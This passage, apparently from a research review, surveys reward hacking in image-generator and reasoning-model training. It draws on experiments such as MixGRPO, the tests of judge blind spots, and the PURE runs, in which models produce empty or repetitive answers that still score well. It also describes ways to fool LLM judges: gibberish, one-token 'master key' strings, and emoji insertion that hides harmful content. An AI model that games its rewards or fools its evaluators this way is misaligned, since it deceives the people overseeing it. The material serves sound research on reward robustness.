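The share of pictures rated excellent for realism rose to 38.9%, although the ordinary HPSv2.1 score didn't rise. Some of the gap is unsurprising, since SRPO's reward explicitly targeted realism and Direct-Align's didn't. But the share rated excellent for aesthetics rose almost as sharply, from 9.8% to 40.5%. Annotators also lowered a picture's realism rating for each fault it showed compared with the others, so SRPO's pictures may have lowered the other methods' ratings. That still wouldn't explain why Direct-Align did worse than untrained FLUX, which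 was compared with the same SRPO pictures.

SRPO is built on Direct-Align and also trains early steps, so its success isn't evidence against training them. Its success suggests that a designer with a flawed image judge would gain more by correcting the judge than by restricting which steps are trained.

### Letting the original model finish the picture

Another way to separate early from late decisions is to switch models partway through generating a picture. Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this in *MixGRPO* with a model they had trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each output with the average of its group. The pictures in a group have to differ, so GRPO methods for images add random noise during generation. MixGRPO adds it at only four of the 25 steps and trains the model on only those four. The four-step window starts at the first step and moves towards the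 last as training goes on.

After training, the trained model generated the first part of each picture and the original model finished it. Li and colleagues call this hybrid inference and offer it as a remedy for reward hacking. The scores were:

| Share of steps by the trained model | HPSv2.1 | UnifiedReward | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.313 | 3.369 | 1.089 | 0.226 |
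| 20% | 0.342 | 3.386 | 1.372 | 0.233 |
| 40% | 0.356 | 3.395 | 1.539 | 0.235 |
| 60% | 0.362 | 3.407 | 1.598 | 0.236 |
| 80% | 0.366 | 3.411 | 1.610 | 0.238 |
| 100% | 0.369 | 3.378 | 1.607 | 0.238 |

Using the trained model for the first fifth of the steps produces about half of the total rise in HPSv2.1, and using it for the first four-fifths produces 95%. Using it for the last fifth as well adds only 0.003 to HPSv2.1 but lowers UnifiedReward by 0.033, erasing most of that score's earlier gain. This supports the idea that training improves the early denoising steps but does damage in the late ones. The trained weights are the same in every row except the first, so the rows differ only in which steps the trained model handles.

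However, the table doesn't show a steady decline from coarse to fine steps. Training on the first fifth of the steps raised UnifiedReward by about 0.6 for each point gained in HPSv2.1, while training on the third fifth raised it by about 2. Only training on the final fifth did harm, so the evidence supports leaving out the final steps more than it supports training only the steps that set the layout.

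It isn't clear whether UnifiedReward was held out from training here. Li and colleagues list it among the four reward models they use, but in an appendix on a related experiment they name only the other three as training rewards. If UnifiedReward was used in training, the drop in its score shows a conflict between the training rewards and is weaker evidence of hacking. The drop is also about as large as the differences between some of their other training settings. They chose 80% as the best handover point partly by looking at the images, and they report no human ratings for this comparison.

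The paper also labels the trained model's steps inconsistently, giving them a low signal-to-noise ratio in one sentence and a high one in another. The low ratio must be correct, because generation begins with noise. The trained model goes first in both sentences, so the reading of the table doesn't change.

The training window moved forward by one step every 20 or 25 iterations, and training lasted at most 300 iterations, so the window would never have reached the last five of the 25 steps. Yet the trained model lowered UnifiedReward at those steps. Most likely, updates made at earlier steps also changed how the model behaved at later ones, because the steps share weights. If so, restricting training to early steps isn't enough to protect the late ones, and the original model has to finish the image.

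Li and colleagues also ran a test with HPSv2.1 as the only training reward, so UnifiedReward was clearly held out. DanceGRPO, which they ran on 14 randomly chosen steps out of 25, raised HPSv2.1 from 0.313 to 0.367, while UnifiedReward fell from 3.370 to 3.270. MixGRPO raised HPSv2.1 to 0.373 and left UnifiedReward unchanged at 3.370. It also scored higher than DanceGRPO on ImageReward, with 1.396 against 1.141. Starting from the early steps was thus associated with better held-out scores and a slightly higher training score. But MixGRPO also adds noise at fewer steps, so the timing of the updates may not be the whole reason.

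### The cost of training only the first steps

Li and colleagues tested MixGRPO with the training window frozen at the early steps, which is the obvious remedy if late steps cause most of the trouble. The frozen window scored 0.354 on HPSv2.1 and 3.403 on UnifiedReward, lower than the sliding window's 0.367 and 3.418. A window that moved to a random position at each iteration scored 0.365 and 3.388.

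Early-only training therefore scored lower than the random window on the training judge and slightly higher on UnifiedReward. The claim predicts this pattern, though the differences are small. Compared with the sliding window, early-only training simply did worse. These pictures may already have been made with hybrid inference, because Li and colleagues say they applied it to the methods they compared against, and the scores in the 80% row of their hybrid table are identical to those of one of their ordinary training runs.

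The same restriction did worse in DanceGRPO. Training only the first four steps gave almost the same HPSv2.1 score as training four steps chosen at random (0.333 against 0.334), but lower scores on UnifiedReward (3.325 against 3.374) and ImageReward (1.235 against 1.335). The UnifiedReward score was also below the untrained model's 3.370.

The two methods may disagree because they add noise at different steps. DanceGRPO adds noise at every step, so two pictures in a group can get different scores because of noise added after the fourth step. Training on the first four steps then rewards or punishes layout choices for differences they didn't cause. MixGRPO adds noise only at the steps it is training, which ties the differences in score more closely to those steps. Li and colleagues say that this focuses the updates in general, but they didn't test what explains this particular result.

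Slowing the sliding window gave slight evidence of the same problem. When the window moved every 30 iterations instead of every 25, training spent longer on each early step, and the HPSv2.1 score fell from 0.367 to 0.350 and UnifiedReward from 3.418 to 3.385. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization of certain steps. The training judge's score fell too, so this isn't a clear case of hacking.

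### Skipping both ends

Two methods from 2026 avoid training on the earliest and latest steps. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the first steps are too chaotic to train on. The picture has hardly formed, so its final score is a poor measure of whether a particular early step was good. Their method, AdaScope, estimates the finished picture at each step. It starts training once the match between that estimate and the prompt changes steadily, and stops once the gain in reward levels off. On average it trained from about step 5 to step 32.

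The AdaScope experiments compared several existing methods with and without AdaScope at the same training score. One was DDPO, which gives every denoising step the score of the finished picture. At an automatic aesthetic score of 7, DDPO with AdaScope produced more varied pictures than DDPO alone, with a diversity measure of 0.672 against 0.581. It also did better on two measures not used in training, with 1.03 against 0.97 on ImageReward and 21.7 against 21.4 on PickScore. It reached the aesthetic score of 7 in 5.2 hours, compared with 12.3 for DDPO alone.

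This comparison is fairer than the interval experiment in one important respect, because it holds the training score equal. But AdaScope didn't always help. Adding it to another method, D3PO, lowered ImageReward from 0.89 to 0.76 at the same aesthetic score. AdaScope also leaves out steps at both ends, so we can't tell from these results which end mattered, and the paper's further tests only compare adaptive windows with fixed ones. The experiments are therefore consistent with the paper's explanation that late training causes hacking, but they don't establish it.

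SGPO goes further and gives each stage a different reward. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, reward the early steps for moving away from the starting noise and apply the preference judge only in the middle. In the late steps the reward is

−½·‖x̂₀(x_t) − x₀ᵖʳᵉ‖²

where x₀ᵖʳᵉ is the original model's picture for the same prompt. The closer the estimated picture stays to that one, the higher the reward. This is a softer version of letting the original model finish the job.

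When training was stopped near an aesthetic score of 6, SGPO kept much more of the quality that the aesthetic judge doesn't measure than DDPO did. SGPO's ImageReward was 0.998, compared with 0.897 for DDPO and 0.916 for the untrained model. Its FID, which measures how much a set of images differs statistically from a reference set (lower is better), was 49.4, compared with 95.2 for DDPO. SGPO's aesthetic score was slightly lower, 5.97 against 6.00, but that difference is unlikely to explain the gap.

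A second test, with PickScore as the training judge, added the method's parts one at a time. Applying the preference reward only in the middle steps raised the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.73, while the score for how well the picture matched the prompt stayed at 0.239. Adding the late pull towards the original picture raised the match score to 0.244 and did not change the aesthetic score. This is some evidence that protecting late steps has its own benefit. However, the middle-stage reward also includes a bonus for exploration, so the aesthetic gain can't be attributed to timing alone.

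Together with the DanceGRPO result, this work gives a reason to doubt that the earliest decisions are automatically the best ones to reward. They affect the layout most, but the judge's score for the finished picture also depends on everything that happened afterwards.

### Scoring every step

Another approach is to train all the denoising steps but score each one separately. This makes the scoring finer without changing how finely the model is updated. If the claim that coarser rewards resist gaming better also applied to scoring, this approach should make reward hacking worse.

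An early example was TDPO, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 to reduce over-optimization. It trains an extra network, called a critic, to estimate a reward for each intermediate step. TDPO did poorly in later comparisons. In the test of SGPO, at an aesthetic score of about 6, TDPO had the worst FID (101.4) and the lowest diversity of the methods compared. In the test of AdaScope, at an aesthetic score of 7, TDPO's ImageReward was −0.47, compared with 0.97 for DDPO. The same research group ran both tests to promote its own methods, so some caution is warranted, but the gaps are large. They make it hard to believe that scoring every step prevents hacking in general.

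Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, dispense with the extra network. From each intermediate state, they let the generator finish the picture without adding any more noise, and the judge scores the result, R_t. The reward for a step is the change it makes:

ΔR_t = R_{t−1} − R_t

where t counts down to 0 at the finished picture. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel over a whole picture, leaving R₀ − R_T, the final score minus the score expected at the outset. The method therefore inherits the judge's faults. If the judge likes glossy pictures, the step that adds the gloss now gets the credit for it directly.

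When PickScore was the reward, DenseGRPO scored 24.64 on the test prompts, compared with 23.31 for Flow-GRPO, which gives every step the final score. On a separate set of prompts, DenseGRPO also scored higher than Flow-GRPO on aesthetics (6.35 vs. 5.92) and ImageReward (1.41 vs. 1.28), but lower on DeQA, a measure of technical image quality (4.06 vs. 4.22). When the reward was for placing the right objects in the picture, DenseGRPO scored lower than Flow-GRPO on both DeQA (3.83 vs. 4.01) and UnifiedReward (3.03 vs. 3.18). Its UnifiedReward score was also slightly below the untrained model's 3.06. Deng and colleagues acknowledge slight reward hacking in some tasks.

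DenseGRPO also raised the training judge's score more than Flow-GRPO did, so these figures don't show that it hacks more for the same gain. They do show that more precise credit helps training raise the score, which is useful only to the extent that the score measures what we want.

Another of their experiments shows that the usefulness of scoring an early decision depends heavily on how the finished picture is obtained. Estimating it in a single jump gave worse results than Flow-GRPO. Carrying out all the remaining steps before judging gave the best results, but took 19 GPU hours for 20 training steps, compared with 11 for the single jump.

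Deng and colleagues suggest another reason late steps may be hard to train. With Flow-GRPO's usual amount of noise, nearly every picture they sampled at some late steps lost score, so GRPO could only reinforce the least damaged one. Reducing the noise gave a better balance of gains and losses. Li and colleagues likewise suspect that leftover grain leads judges to reward texture at the expense of structure, although a cleaner sampler raised UnifiedReward only from 3.418 to 3.419. Some of the trouble with late steps may therefore come from how these methods explore, and a better sampler might reduce it.

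The third method, *PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), adds a reward at each step for the intermediate state's distance from the starting noise, ‖x_t − x_T‖², without using a judge of quality. This encourages the generator to form the picture sooner. The reward shrinks as the picture becomes clean, while a KL penalty for departing from the original model grows. During training, PAST also ends generation early when the picture looks clean enough and matches the prompt.

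They argue that both the step reward and the early stop reduce hacking. Their comparison with DDPO at an aesthetic score of 6.5 can't separate these effects from each other or from the growing penalty. It also shows little hacking to reduce. When both models ran all the generation steps, PAST scored 21.84 on PickScore and 1.01 on ImageReward, while DDPO scored 21.72 and 1.00.

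## Tests of judges: errors they miss in texture, wording and layout

In training experiments, a judge's errors are hard to separate from the effects of the training method. A more direct test is to show the judge outputs of known quality, or to search for bad outputs that it scores highly. Judges tested this way have many weaknesses in assessing texture and wording, but some also overlook a third arm, an empty background or a missing answer.

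### What image judges like

HPSv2 favors reddish tones, PickScore favors purple and ImageReward favors overexposure. Shen and colleagues add that such models tend to favor smooth pictures with little detail. The models learn from people's choices between pictures, and people often disagree. Annotators agreed 65.7% of the time on ImageReward's test set and 59.7% on the data behind HPSv2. With labels this noisy, a model may well pick up surface features that happen to be common in the preferred pictures.

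In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator against four judges and described the damage each caused. CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, led to blur and pixelated texture. HPS led to oversaturated colors and vertical stripes. HP, a newer judge, led to artifacts along edges. ICT, also newer, did the least damage, but it made pictures too smooth and lacking in depth.

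All of this damage affects surface details. But Ba and colleagues updated only the last two denoising steps, which have little influence on layout, so their experiment was unlikely to expose mistakes about layout. Image judges may be known for giving high scores to tinted, glossy images partly because early methods also trained late steps.

They also measured how often each judge predicted which of two pictures people preferred. CLIP was right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP about 88%. When they trained on all four together, damage typical of HPS appeared by step 200. After they removed HPS, damage typical of CLIP appeared by step 600. The two most accurate judges were still stable at step 800. But HPS failed before CLIP despite being more accurate, so accuracy on ordinary pictures seems to be only a rough guide to how well a judge withstands training.

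### Extra limbs and merged bodies

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared judges of beauty with judges that check a picture against its prompt. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds a picture as a sequence of tokens rather than by denoising, so the updates weren't confined to late steps. The rewards included HPS; GDino, an object detector that checks for the requested objects; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt.

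Training on the HPS reward produced vivid, over-saturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. Training on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the objects, which scored lower for beauty. Every reward also led to malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures to test whether the judges could detect such faults. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but only one contained artifacts.

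| Judge | What it mainly scores | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Aesthetic Score | Beauty | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| GDino | Requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | Match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 |
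| UnifiedReward | Quality and match | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | Artifacts | 161 | 2 | 39 |

A coin toss would favour the clean picture about 101 times, give or take 7. HPS and DeQA therefore did no better than chance, and Aesthetic Score and MANIQA tended to favour the flawed pictures. GDino and ORM gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of pairs, but were usually right when their scores differed. A tied score neither encourages nor discourages flaws such as a third arm during training.

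ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. It asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is

p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. An automatic procedure reworded the question repeatedly, keeping the versions that best separated flawed pictures from clean ones. This took only about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward's lead in the table is unsurprising, since it was the only judge built for the task, but it shows that the faults are easy enough to detect when a judge looks for them.

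Adding it to training also helped. The table below gives results for the larger version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades pictures generated from a set of prompts.

| Reward used in training | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward added | Beauty | Beauty with ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | – | 0.553 | – |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
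| GDino | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |

HPS training made the model's pictures more beautiful but less realistic, as one would expect from reward hacking. Combining HPS with GDino raised realism slightly above its starting point, although each reward alone had lowered it. Hong and colleagues call the combination a partial remedy because its pictures still contained artifacts and saturated colours. ArtifactReward raised realism much further, but reduced beauty somewhat when HPS was among the rewards.

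The results for the smaller version of Janus-Pro are less alarming. HPS training raised its realism score from 0.355 to 0.452, even though malformed objects were common. Training can evidently exploit flaws that a judge misses and still improve the pictures overall, at least as rated by GPT-4o, which may miss some artifacts itself.

Hong and colleagues call these faults "structural", but they mean the structure of single objects. A bent racket can be in the right place in a well-composed scene. These faults are coarser than texture but finer than layout, so rewarding only the layout may not prevent them.

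### When the judge checks only the objects

Judges that check for objects can also leave the layout open to gaming. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained generators on GenEval, which checks whether a picture's objects match the prompt. One model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.98. The objects were correct, but the pictures often had simplified or missing backgrounds and repeated structures. Rewards based on human preference led to recurring styles, colours and visual templates. Liang and colleagues found that checkable rewards such as GenEval typically caused more severe damage, which could appear very early in training.

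The generator exploits a structural gap in GenEval, which doesn't reward a background, so leaving it out doesn't lower the reward. Training only the early denoising steps would probably not help, because those steps largely determine whether there is a background. It might even concentrate training on the decisions that GenEval covers worst. Liang and colleagues trained on the whole denoising process, so their results don't test this directly. They also show the damage in example pictures but don't measure how common it was.

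A KL penalty only slowed the hacking. Runs with and without the penalty looked similarly damaged at comparable scores. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the penalty resembled early stopping. Adding HPS to GenEval restored richer scenes and delayed the hacking, but the model could still come to rely on shortcuts if training ran long enough.

Combining judges thus helps most when one detects what the other misses. It helps less when both respond to the same feature but reward opposite extremes. Shen and colleagues give the example of combining CLIPScore, which favors underexposed pictures, with HPSv2.1, which favors saturated ones. They regard this as a compromise between two biases rather than a correction of either. Ba and colleagues went further by dropping judges once the damage they typically cause appeared. In human comparisons, their method beat a weighted mix of all four judges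 about 80% of the time. However, it also changed the training target, so dropping judges may not account for the whole gain.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Text judges can give high scores to meaningless outputs. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked two reward models, one of which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models. The attacker could see only the models' scores, not their inner workings. Depending on the version of the attack and the target, between 93% and 100% of the gibberish responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. In the most successful version, the gibberish scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers.

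These judges don't score all nonsense highly. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 on the top-ranked model, and none scored higher than GPT-5's answer. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of extreme errors when they tested random sequences, but random sampling can miss the outputs that training finds.

The judge's error also depended on how much of the sequence it was given, rather than building up from many small errors. In one version of the attack, Zhang and colleagues cut the responses short at various points. The fragments were meaningless at any length. The first 1,792 tokens averaged about 7, well below GPT-5's average, but the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than 30.

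Ordinary training would probably not reach these outputs. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with a standard algorithm, but a fixed substitution replaced each token it wrote with different text before it reached the judge, so the search started from gibberish. A model that starts from fluent answers would have to get there through text that mostly scores badly, and a KL penalty, which the attack left out, would discourage this further. The result shows how large a judge's errors can be but gives little evidence of how often training finds them.

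### Short strings that pass for answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe another weakness, which appeared during ordinary training, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model on reasoning problems, using a language model to compare each response to a reference answer. The training collapsed, and responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, consisting only of openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

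Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such strings, including a lone colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of problems. The strings are the same for every question, so the attack needs no access to the judge. The average acceptance rate was 81% for LLaMA3-70B, 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, 15% for GPT-4o and 12% for Claude 4. Current judges are much more capable than these, so the rates may no longer be typical. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that short sequences of control tokens can also flip a judge's yes-or-no decision.

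But greater capability didn't reliably help. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters graded accurately with relatively few false acceptances, while the largest accepted the empty responses more often. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, says the likely cause is that judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of assessing the response, and that larger models do so more. Consistent with this, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on harder mathematics. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions, for which a judge often needs to see the question.

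Asking judges to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote over five attempts, lowered the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51% but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter version from 13% to 40%. Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Judges trained on this data accepted the ten strings less than 1% of the time, although none of those strings appeared in the added examples. The smaller judge agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

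The judge overlooked that the response contained no answer. That is a very coarse error, so it would be misleading to count it as a weakness in fine details just because the strings are short. The trained model had also changed a coarse decision, whether to attempt the problem. By contrast, the same survey describes an attack that does work at the level of wording. Inserting characters or emojis into words changes how the judge's software splits them into tokens, which makes harmful content harder for the judge to recognise.

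### Do judges see texture before shape?

Image judges make surface errors possibly because neural networks rely too much on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they went by shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, did so only 22.1% of the time.

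The training data appeared to be responsible. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. When trained on these pictures, the same network chose shape 81% of the time. For a network that could examine only patches nine pixels wide, the five best guesses included the right label 70% of the time on ordinary pictures but 10% of the time on repainted ones. Training on ordinary pictures therefore does little to make a classifier learn overall shape.

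Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this interpretation. In the original test, the borrowed texture often included pieces of outline and covered the background as well as the object. They removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. This is good evidence that the classifier depended mainly on local shapes. It is compatible with the finding that the classifier follows texture when texture conflicts with overall shape, because a network can prefer one cue and still manage without it.

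The evidence on CLIP is more relevant here because HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of it. A version of CLIP came closest to people of the networks Burgert and colleagues tested, keeping 95% of its accuracy without texture. But in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024), a version of CLIP chose shape over texture only about 60% of the time. Most vision-language models chose shape 53% to 74% of the time, which is more often than ResNet-50 but far less often than people.

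Newer models still differ from people in a related test. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined the blurred, coarse pattern of one object with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse object 79.5% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 60%, Qwen3.5-9B 56% and two Gemma 4 models 42% and 44%. Asking for the coarse object raised the larger Gemma model's rate only from 44% to 57%, so a designer can't assume that telling a judge to focus on overall structure will make it do so.

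These tests ask models to name objects, not to score pictures, so they offer only indirect evidence about reward models. If a judge gives texture too much weight, changing the texture of a picture is an easy way to raise the score it gets. Recognising objects also depends surprisingly little on how their parts are arranged. When Burgert and colleagues cut images into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, CLIP kept 96% of its accuracy, about the same as people. People can recognise a shuffled cat and still see that something is wrong with it, but a judge built on features learned for recognition may miss the problem. This could explain why HPS did no better than chance at spotting extra limbs.

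What a judge was built to check therefore seems to predict its weaknesses better than whether a decision is coarse or fine. Preference models often miss faults in texture and anatomy, which is some reason to keep their rewards away from the late denoising steps. An object checker calls for keeping its rewards away from the early steps instead, because it does not check layout.

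## Rewarding reasoning steps against rewarding final answers

Maths problems make it easy to compare scoring a whole solution with scoring its parts. A program can check the final answer against the known one, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. PRMs are useful for choosing among finished solutions, but training a model to maximise their scores has repeatedly led to gaming. These experiments vary which parts of a solution are scored but mostly don't vary which parts training can change, because training can change every token under either kind of reward. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about which decisions a reward should shape.

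### Why step rewards looked promising

A reward for the final answer alone gives no credit for the correct steps in a partly successful solution, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix*. It also gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how common such bad reasoning is. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on school word problems, then had people check the steps behind its correct answers. The training reward came from a final-answer check or from one of two learned reward models. The outcome reward model learned from final answers to predict whether a partial solution would end correctly, and the PRM learned from human marks on individual steps. Some versions first learned to imitate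 worked solutions written by people. In the tests below, each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and a reward model chose one.

| Imitated worked solutions first | Source of the training reward | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Final-answer check | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| No | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Yes | Final-answer check | 14.2% | 3.7% |
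| Yes | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Yes | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding final answers without worked solutions left a wrong step in about one in eight correct answers (12.4%), compared with one in 26 for the PRM. This contrast helped make the case for step rewards. But the final-answer check did as well as the PRM when the system was first trained to imitate worked solutions, so most of the difference may come from the imitation. The measurements are also noisy. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both human raters must agree that a step is wrong, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

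Comparing the PRM with the outcome reward model is the fairest way to compare step rewards with final-answer rewards, because both are learned models. From the same starting point, they did about equally well. This is mildly encouraging for step rewards, because training with the PRM picked the best of 96 candidates at every step, giving small scoring errors many chances to accumulate. However, training ran for only five rounds, so the optimization pressure was light. The two reward models were also more alike than one would expect from their names, since the outcome reward model's predictions agreed more closely with human marks on the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on.

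In 2023, Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step* along with PRM800K, a large dataset in which people marked whether each reasoning step was correct. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers typically use a process reward model (PRM) trained on such data. A language model writes several solutions, the PRM scores every step, and the solution with the highest minimum step score is selected. This works better than taking the most common answer or using other kinds of reward model.

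### Selecting solutions and training on the scores

Using a PRM to select solutions leaves the language model unchanged, so the PRM scores only the kinds of solution the model ordinarily writes, and only as many as it writes for one problem. Training with the PRM makes high-scoring solutions more common, and the PRM then scores new solutions from the changed model. Any mistake that raises scores can therefore become more common from one round to the next.

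In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek explained why they had not relied on process reward models (PRMs) to train their reasoning model. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels could be poor, and human labels didn't scale. They also wrote that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training process. They still found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

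Their account is short and gives no measurements of the hacking. They caution that their failures don't prove the approach can't work. They preferred rule-based checks and language models that compare an answer with a reference, and considered both robust. The language-model comparison looks less robust after the training collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. PRMs are often better than outcome reward models for selecting or searching among multi-step solutions when reliable step scores are available. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can work better and PRMs may be severely hacked. They suggest that PRM scores are noisier, perhaps because there are too few labelled steps to learn from.

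### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Cheng and colleagues blame much of the hacking on how training combines the scores. Reinforcement learning usually values a decision by the total reward that follows it. For step t of an n-step solution, this is

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗ·r_n

where r is a step's score and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, ten steps scoring 0.6 each earn 6.0, while three steps scoring 0.9 each earn only 2.7. The mediocre solution wins because it is longer. As with the bonuses that potential-based shaping was designed to repair, the system can earn more by collecting small rewards than by finishing the task.

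The sum can also favour the wrong kind of step. Cheng and colleagues describe a solution from training that had three planning steps followed by six working steps, and went wrong partway through. The planning steps scored well, so the sum gave them advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six working steps had negative advantages, including some that the PRM had scored highly, because low scores came after them. Training on this solution would make planning steps more likely and working steps less likely.

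Their method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. If step w has the lowest score, the return becomes

G_t = r_w for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w

By this measure the three steps at 0.9 beat the ten at 0.6, as they should. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and then adds as usual:

r_i* = r_i · e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T)

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 combine to about 0.20, where an ordinary sum would give 2.0. Cheng and colleagues showed the effect with T = 1 on the solution that went wrong partway through. Every step became less likely, with the largest drop at the first wrong step.

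Taking the minimum step score removes the incentive to add steps, since an extra step can never raise the minimum. But leaving out a step can't lower it either, if the other scores stay the same. A solution with one harmless step can therefore score as well as a complete proof, or better, because each additional step in the proof could receive a low score.

Cheng and colleagues tested both rules on about 8,000 competition problems, using a PRM they had trained on PRM800K. With the sum, training of a 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, the model's average score on five test sets was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the five scores averaged 48.3% (the paper gives the average as 49.3%). Training on final-answer checks alone also gave 48.3%, but needed about three times as many updates as the minimum to reach the same accuracy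 on one of the test sets.

Using the minimum only delayed the hacking. At update 270, the step rewards rose while the number of correct answers dropped sharply, and something similar happened in every run that used only the PRM. The averages above come from the best version saved during training, so they don't reflect the later drop in correct answers.

### Three ways to game a step judge

The PURE experiments produced three kinds of hacking. With summed scores, the model learned to plan without solving the problem.

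The second hack was to write the entire solution as one step. It came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts to calculate advantages. An early version subtracted the other solutions' average step score once for every step, so solutions with more steps lost more. In *Logs of PURE*, the team's training records, the number of steps fell to one per answer. Calculating the baseline per token, with a fixed maximum length, avoided this. The PRM's scores were the same under either baseline, so the hack came from how the reward was calculated rather than from a mistake in judging a step.

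In the third hack, the model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so it scores a step without information about whether anything follows. Cheng and colleagues think this weakness is unavoidable in PRMs of this design, and that models that write a critique before scoring might do better.

In all three hacks, the model changed the structure of its answer, even though the judge was scoring small pieces. It changed whether it attempted the problem, how it divided up the work, or whether it replied at all. Rewarding fine details can therefore still distort structural decisions.

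Training with the minimum improved when Cheng and colleagues added a reward for correct final answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems. It was then about as stable as training on final-answer checks alone, and the average score rose from 48.3% to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one contest set of 40 questions, where correct answers rose from 24 to 33. Two other base models gained 2 to 3 points, which makes the benefit more believable, but its size is still uncertain.

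The logs also weaken the claim that summing is the main cause of hacking. Training on summed scores still collapsed with checked answers for 800 problems, but it was stable and reached 51.2% with checked answers for all 8,000. Summing seems to be dangerous mainly when little else in training pushes the model to solve the problems. But more checking wasn't always better. Training on the minimum score instead of the sum gave an average of 48.3% with 80 checked answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with 8,000.

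Final-answer checks also miss some gaming. In another run, Cheng and colleagues kept the checks but doubled the weight of the step rewards. Long, highly repetitive solutions began to reach correct answers, so they passed the checks. The PRM missed the repetition too, because its training data contained nothing like it. Training collapsed within five updates. When the team used a program to detect repetition and withheld the reward, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program couldn't detect.

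### Step judges under increasing pressure

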